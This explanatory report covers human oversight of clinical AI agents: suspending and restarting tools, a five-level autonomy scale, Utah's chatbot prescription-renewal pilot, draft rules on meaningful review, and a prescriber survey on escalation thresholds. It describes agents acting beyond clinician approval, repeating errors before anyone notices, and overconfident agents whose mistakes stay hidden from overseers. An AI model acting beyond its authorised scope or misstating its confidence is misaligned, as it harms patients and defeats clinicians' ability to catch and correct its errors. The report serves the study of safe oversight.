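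Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow ready before launch so that suspending the tool does not disrupt care. For the sepsis alert, nurses could check each new patient's vital signs against a paper chart. At 100 patients a day and two minutes each, this would take about three hours and 20 minutes. The nurses would save about two and a quarter hours by not answering alerts, so the hospital would need roughly one extra hour of nursing time a day.

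When a clinic stops using a note-taking tool, its doctors have to type their notes instead. A clinic that had used the time saved to book more patients would soon run late, and doctors might leave things out of their notes to catch up. Managers would have to shorten the appointment list the same day.

Hospitals can find these problems by rehearsing a shutdown. They could turn the tool off on a quiet weekday, time how long it takes to notify every ward, and count how many patients get the substitute check. Rehearsals also help staff stay able to work without the tool, a skill they may lose if it is never off.

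Restarting a tool should be harder than suspending it. One person can suspend it on suspicion, because a short suspension does limited harm if there is a working substitute. Before restarting it, the clinical owner should explain what went wrong and show from a few days of silent running that the fault has gone. If the cause remains unknown, the committee should review the tool as if it were new.

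## What happens to override when AI acts without a clinician?

When an AI system acts without waiting for a clinician, overriding it means stopping or reversing an action it has already begun. That protects the patient only if somebody notices in time and the effects are reversible. Few systems act without a clinician yet. The best-known example is a Utah pilot that renews prescriptions, and in July 2026 doctors were still checking all of its renewals. In a survey of 136 American prescribers, large majorities opposed letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval.

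### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels. The examples in the table are invented and all concern a patient who asks for more blood pressure tablets.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Shows the patient's latest blood pressure readings |
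| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends an action | Suggests renewing the prescription |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorise | Writes the renewal and waits for a doctor to sign it |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, without approval of each case | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy if the patient meets fixed conditions |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adjusts its approach | Raises or lowers the dose over several months as new readings arrive |

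The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case. It applies to one task in one workflow, so a single product can work at several levels. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes inbox tools that sort patients' messages, draft replies and, in some set-ups, send them. A tool that drafts a reply for a nurse to send is at A2, and one that sends the reply itself is at A3. A hospital could move from A2 to A3 by changing a setting, so a governance committee that approved the drafting should review the sending separately.

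Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs 50 renewals with one click gives explicit authorisation, but it is probably neither informed nor specific to each case. The tool is then nominally at A2 but works much as it would at A3.

### From refusing to undoing

At A2, the AI's action waits for a clinician's approval, so a clinician who is too busy to review it delays the treatment. At A3, the action goes ahead without waiting, and any error goes through if the clinician doesn't have time to check. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses a different scale but also identifies the move from advice to delegated action as the critical transition.

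An action gets harder to undo with time. A doctor who spots a wrong prescription renewal within an hour can cancel it at the pharmacy. A day later the patient may have collected the tablets, so someone has to phone them, and after a week the patient may need treatment for side effects. Adam Hart could refuse to give fluids to a dialysis patient because nobody had started them. If an AI agent had controlled the infusion pump, she might have received some of the fluid before he reached the bed.

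*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a companion paper on AI that controls physical equipment, argues that competence alone should not earn a system permission to act. Its authority should also depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and on whether the possible harm has a limit. For example, if a machine that repositions patients in bed failed these tests, the hospital would have to restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise it.

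*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human checks are most useful before serious or irreversible actions. Following this reasoning, a hospital might let an AI agent order a repeat blood test on its own but require a doctor's signature for the first dose of a blood thinner.

The authority to stop an agent also becomes more important, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If an agent wrongly renews 100 prescriptions a day for five days, switching it off prevents further errors but doesn't help the 500 patients already affected. The hospital needs a log of every action, a quick way to list those patients, and enough staff to contact them.

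### Permissions and evidence for an agent

Liu and Liu propose an "automation scope of practice" that sets out what an AI system may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does for a nurse. For the blood pressure tablets, it might let the agent renew five named drugs for up to 90 days if the patient has had a kidney test in the past year. It might forbid the agent from changing a dose or renewing anything for a pregnant patient.

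Their "autonomy safety case" adds the reasons for granting those permissions. It links the system's authority to evidence from the site where it will work, and states the remaining risks. An ordinary safety case for an A2 tool might rely on the doctor who signs each renewal. At A3 no doctor signs each one, so the hospital would need evidence that the agent recognises patients it should not handle and that staff can cancel a wrong renewal before the patient collects it.

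When the supporting conditions fail, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level or stop. If the agent lost its connection to the laboratory, for example, it could go back to preparing renewals for a doctor to sign. At 100 renewals a day and three minutes each, this would take doctors five hours a day, and a hospital that had cut its staff because the agent worked well might not have enough doctors to do it.

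Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scheme needs independent testing, including tests of whether different reviewers would assign a system to the same level. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly specify how oversight should change as autonomy grows, so hospitals have little else to follow.

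### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. Normally only licensed professionals can prescribe, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive certain rules while a company tests a new technology. Deseret News (2026) reported at the launch that the agreement would last 12 months. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug that a clinician has already prescribed.

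The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before anything goes to the pharmacy. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, when they can still find errors but may be too late to prevent them. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, describes these stages. On Liu and Liu's scale, the pilot starts at A2 and moves to A3 with the 251st request.

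The stages are a sensible precaution, but they can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals.

The pilot has also been small. Between January and September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. At most one group of drugs could have passed both stages by then, even if most of the requests had concerned that group. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the system performs without doctors.

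Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals they reviewed. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state's AI office said the reported incidents ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

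Agreement with doctors is an incomplete measure of safety. The 3% of cases in which doctors and the AI disagree could include the most dangerous ones. Doctors who see the AI's decision before making their own may also agree with it too readily. A better test would have doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer, then follow the patients to find out which decision was right.

### Objections to the pilot

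Utah's doctors had no chance to refuse the pilot before it began. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the pilot had begun. ABC News reported that eleven board members wanted the state to halt the pilot because of the risks of side effects and drug interactions. At the time, a panel of five AI specialists oversaw the pilot, and none of them was a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot already had safeguards and promised the board a larger role in vetting and oversight.

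Critics also worry that the AI may lack patient data it needs. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, and patients need blood tests to take either safely. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in public materials to show that the system can access test results or doctors' notes. They point out, in a line quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that rules can't trigger escalation based on data the system doesn't have.

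In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot, and compared Doctronic's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a doctor in a hurry may renew a drug without opening the record, but a doctor who becomes suspicious can usually look further. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the licensing board, said that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

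Patients may find it hard to get compensation if a renewal harms them. The same JAMA Internal Medicine article reports that Doctronic's terms deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. But Doctronic has malpractice cover, and its agreement with the state (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) does not remove patients' legal remedies. The agreement also requires Doctronic to tell users, before proceeding with their request, that they are dealing with generative AI. This disclosure lets patients decline the service but doesn't help them judge whether a renewal is safe.

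It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission. The company regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, while some experts consider it a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission.

### Utah's next steps

Utah expanded its programme in October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). One pilot lets AI issue a patient's first prescription for acne, but a doctor must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). This review keeps the pilot at A2, although a first prescription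 is a bigger decision than a renewal.

On 24 November Utah published a draft law on clinical AI for its 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement.

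The draft is unusually specific about what "meaningful review" excludes:

- reviewing some outputs but not others
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is finished, without judging the output itself
- sending the output automatically unless a clinician intervenes
- giving the clinician too much to review, or too little time or information to judge each case

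The last item would make workload part of the legal test. A hospital could not call a tool assistive if the doctor who signs every output has only seconds to review each one. Under the second item, Doctronic's after-the-fact checks would not count as meaningful review, though its agreement would still allow the pilot to continue.

Under the draft, anyone who controls a system that acts before review could be sued as a healthcare provider, and control includes the practical ability to disable the system. A hospital that insists on having an off switch might therefore take on more liability than one that leaves the switch with the developer. Legislators could avoid this by excluding the power to stop a system from the definition of control.

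### A federal bill and a transplant trial

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. It would give both the states and the FDA a part in authorising such systems. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

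*The Clinician's Veto* criticises the bill for giving AI complete autonomy without the safeguards prescribers want. FDA clearance could supply some of those safeguards, but the agency has so far focused on a product's overall performance. A system with good average results can still act on cases it should have referred to a clinician.

Evidence from patients is scarce. *The Clinician's Veto* identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, which tested an algorithm called daGOAT (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The patients had received a transplant from a half-matched donor, whose immune cells can attack the recipient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. The algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed a drug that suppresses the immune system, but physicians could veto its decision.

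A veto can mean two things. If the prescription goes ahead unless a doctor objects, the algorithm is at A3, and the setup would not qualify as meaningful review under Utah's draft law. If a doctor must approve each prescription first, the algorithm is at A2. The difference may be small on a transplant ward, where staff watch patients closely. It is much larger for someone at home who receives a renewal from a chatbot, so the trial is a poor guide to pilots like Utah's.

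### What prescribers would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* surveyed 136 American prescribers in 2026, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and this was the most accepted use. Support for the same renewals fell to 14% for patients with complex conditions. It was about 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs.

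The survey then asked about escalation, in which the AI stops and hands a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated version of this safeguard. Another 17% said its presence would affect their willingness "somewhat". The two-thirds may include people who would oppose autonomous prescribing even with the safeguard, since they could also choose the strongest answer.

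There was less agreement about who should set the threshold. No single option had a majority, but 59.5% preferred one of several that the researchers grouped together, including a regulator, an independent clinical board and a body with patient representatives. Only 5.3% chose the AI company. A company that pays doctors to handle escalated cases can save money by lowering the threshold, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone else.

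### What calibration can and can't do

An AI system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Language models tend to be overconfident, so their stated confidence is an unreliable basis for deciding when to involve a human.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 renewal requests and escalates any with confidence below 95%. It handles 800 itself, with an average confidence of 98%. If it is calibrated, about 16 of those 800 decisions will be wrong. If it is overconfident and right only 90% of the time, 80 will be wrong. Clinicians receive the same 200 cases either way, so they cannot tell from their workload that the agent is making five times as many mistakes.

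This may explain why the surveyed prescribers thought poor calibration was worse than no escalation. They rated a calibrated agent and an uncalibrated one against an agent that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The calibrated agent scored 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. The prescribers were judging descriptions, though, and an uncalibrated agent that escalates some of its errors could be safer in practice than one that escalates none.

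Calibration also can't make up for missing information. Suppose 2% of patients on a thyroid drug have a blood result that should stop the renewal, but the agent has no access to blood results. It could give every request 98% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, yet approve all the unsafe renewals. A hospital should therefore combine the confidence threshold with fixed rules, such as escalating any request for that drug when the patient's record has no recent blood test.

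### Two kinds of uncertainty

An AI's output can be uncertain because the medical choice is difficult (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the AI was trained on too little data about patients like the one being treated (epistemic uncertainty). More training data should reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

The survey described both situations without using those names. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the AI's data included few similar patients. About 60% of respondents said the two cases required fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would handle them the same way. Respondents also wanted different information on the screen in each case.

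| What the AI should show the clinician | Several drugs are defensible | The patient is unlike those in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

*The Clinician's Veto* argues that the AI should withhold its recommendation in the second situation, because it has no sound basis for one and the clinician might follow it anyway. The experiments on automation bias support that concern. But the respondents were split, and some wanted both the options and the chance to start from the data alone. A system could provide both by showing the clinical data first and the AI's options only after the clinician has recorded a decision.

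The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in real patients. Someone with a rare disease may face a difficult choice between drugs and also be unlike anyone in the training data. The paper acknowledges that such measurements may be unstable in practice, and that narrow limits on what the AI is allowed to do could be an alternative. For a refill agent, a short list of drugs and clear exclusions would be much easier for a committee to check.

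### Who the prescribers held responsible

The survey also asked who was responsible when a new prescription from an AI caused a serious reaction. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient from 0 to 5 in four scenarios. In two, the AI acted without telling the clinician. In the other two, it escalated the case and stated its confidence, and the clinician agreed with it.

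On average, respondents gave the organisations more responsibility than the individuals in all four scenarios. The evidence for this difference was weakest when the AI had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed. Respondents gave patients the least responsibility throughout, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

When the AI acted alone and was wrong, the company's rating was 0.29 points higher if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. When the AI escalated the case to a clinician, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points lower if the AI had been confident. The paper concludes that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI reveals its uncertainty and they can make a real decision. These differences are small on a six-point scale. In the escalated cases, unlike the others, the AI disclosed its confidence and a clinician reviewed and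 approved the prescription, so the survey can't show which of these differences mattered.

Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and rural doctors who struggle to keep up with renewals might answer differently. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. Sampling error alone puts the 67.4% figure between about 59% and 75%. The survey also did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they had little time to review a case.

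The paper argues that its safeguards would remove much of what people normally mean by autonomy. That is true of the escalated cases, but in the example above, the agent still handles 800 of 1,000 requests without a clinician, so a hospital would need to vet it as an A3 system.

### Should AI earn authority, or a licence?

The American Medical Association published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence and includes four questions to guide liability and licensure. The association also wants developers and hospitals to share liability, and it opposes licensing AI as a physician. Medical licensing depends on the holder being able to answer to a board and lose the right to practise. To license AI, a board would need power over the company that makes it, and would have to decide whether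 a new version needed a new licence.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group, wants states to license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Its model law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), would give a new system a provisional licence for two years and a full one once it performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

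The model law would settle one problem in Utah by recognising a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on the service. Its approval process is much weaker. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, so an understaffed regulator could approve a system without examining it.

State medical boards favour a stricter approach. Their national federation wants AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, to meet physician-level standards (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations would take effect in a state only if its board adopted them.

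Staged autonomy is a practical way to apply the AMA's principle. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three stages. The AI first watches for problems and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions under continued supervision. It moves up only after showing that it is reliable at the current stage. The paper also proposes having a more capable model examine uncertain cases before a person does, so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed. This could save a lot of time, but the two models may make the same mistakes, so clinicians should still check some of the cases that the second model clears.

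A stage should end when the system meets a standard set in advance, not just when it has handled a certain number of cases. The hospital or regulator should also be willing to return the system to an earlier stage. Success at one stage is limited evidence that the system will succeed at the next, because a reviewer who quietly corrects the AI's mistakes makes the combined results better than the AI would achieve alone.

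### When sign-off withholds care

Requiring a clinician to approve every action can leave patients untreated if there are too few clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce makes a similar argument, saying that shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate behavioural healthcare and that routine renewals cause delays. The behavioural healthcare figure is weak support for automating blood pressure renewals, but a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for a signature can come to harm. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients.

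The argument is strongest where no clinician is available. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes software in Tanzania that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and can work in remote places without a trained reader. If the law required a radiologist to approve every result, some clinics could not offer the test.

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 X-rays a week, 50 of them from people with tuberculosis, and the AI finds 40 of those cases. The clinic's one reader can check 400 X-rays a week. If the reader and the AI together find 90% of the cases in the X-rays they check, but nobody gets a result without the reader's approval, the clinic will find about 18 cases that week and leave 600 people waiting. The AI acting alone would find more than twice as many cases.

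A better plan would be for the AI to report all the results and the reader to check the 400 that the AI is least sure of. If those included six of the ten missed cases, and the reader found five of them without rejecting any correct results, the clinic would find 45 cases. These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence on how much care sign-off rules withhold in practice. The best plan also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A healthy person whom the AI flags for tuberculosis can have another test, but a patient who wrongly receives a powerful drug may suffer lasting harm.

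A second reason to drop mandatory sign-off is greater accuracy, since clinicians who review a very accurate AI can introduce more errors than they correct. But showing that this is true of a particular system requires accuracy figures from the patients it will treat, including those with missing records, and Doctronic's agreement rate can't provide them. Renewal requests also give doctors a chance to notice that a patient is overdue for a visit, and one prescriber in the survey worried about losing track of follow-ups if the requests stopped.

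Even where clinicians are scarce, *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* would keep its requirement that patients and clinicians can demand a human review. This is less work than approving every result, because the reviewer sees only the cases people question. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis to test. A clinic with no one to read images would need to arrange reviews by phone or send the image elsewhere.

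However, an override that depends on requests has a serious gap. The patients in Tanzania may not know that software read their X-ray. Even if they knew, a person with tuberculosis who received a negative result would have little reason to challenge it. The clinic would have to look for missed cases itself, for example by having a remote radiologist read a random sample of negative X-rays and by calling back anyone whose cough persists.
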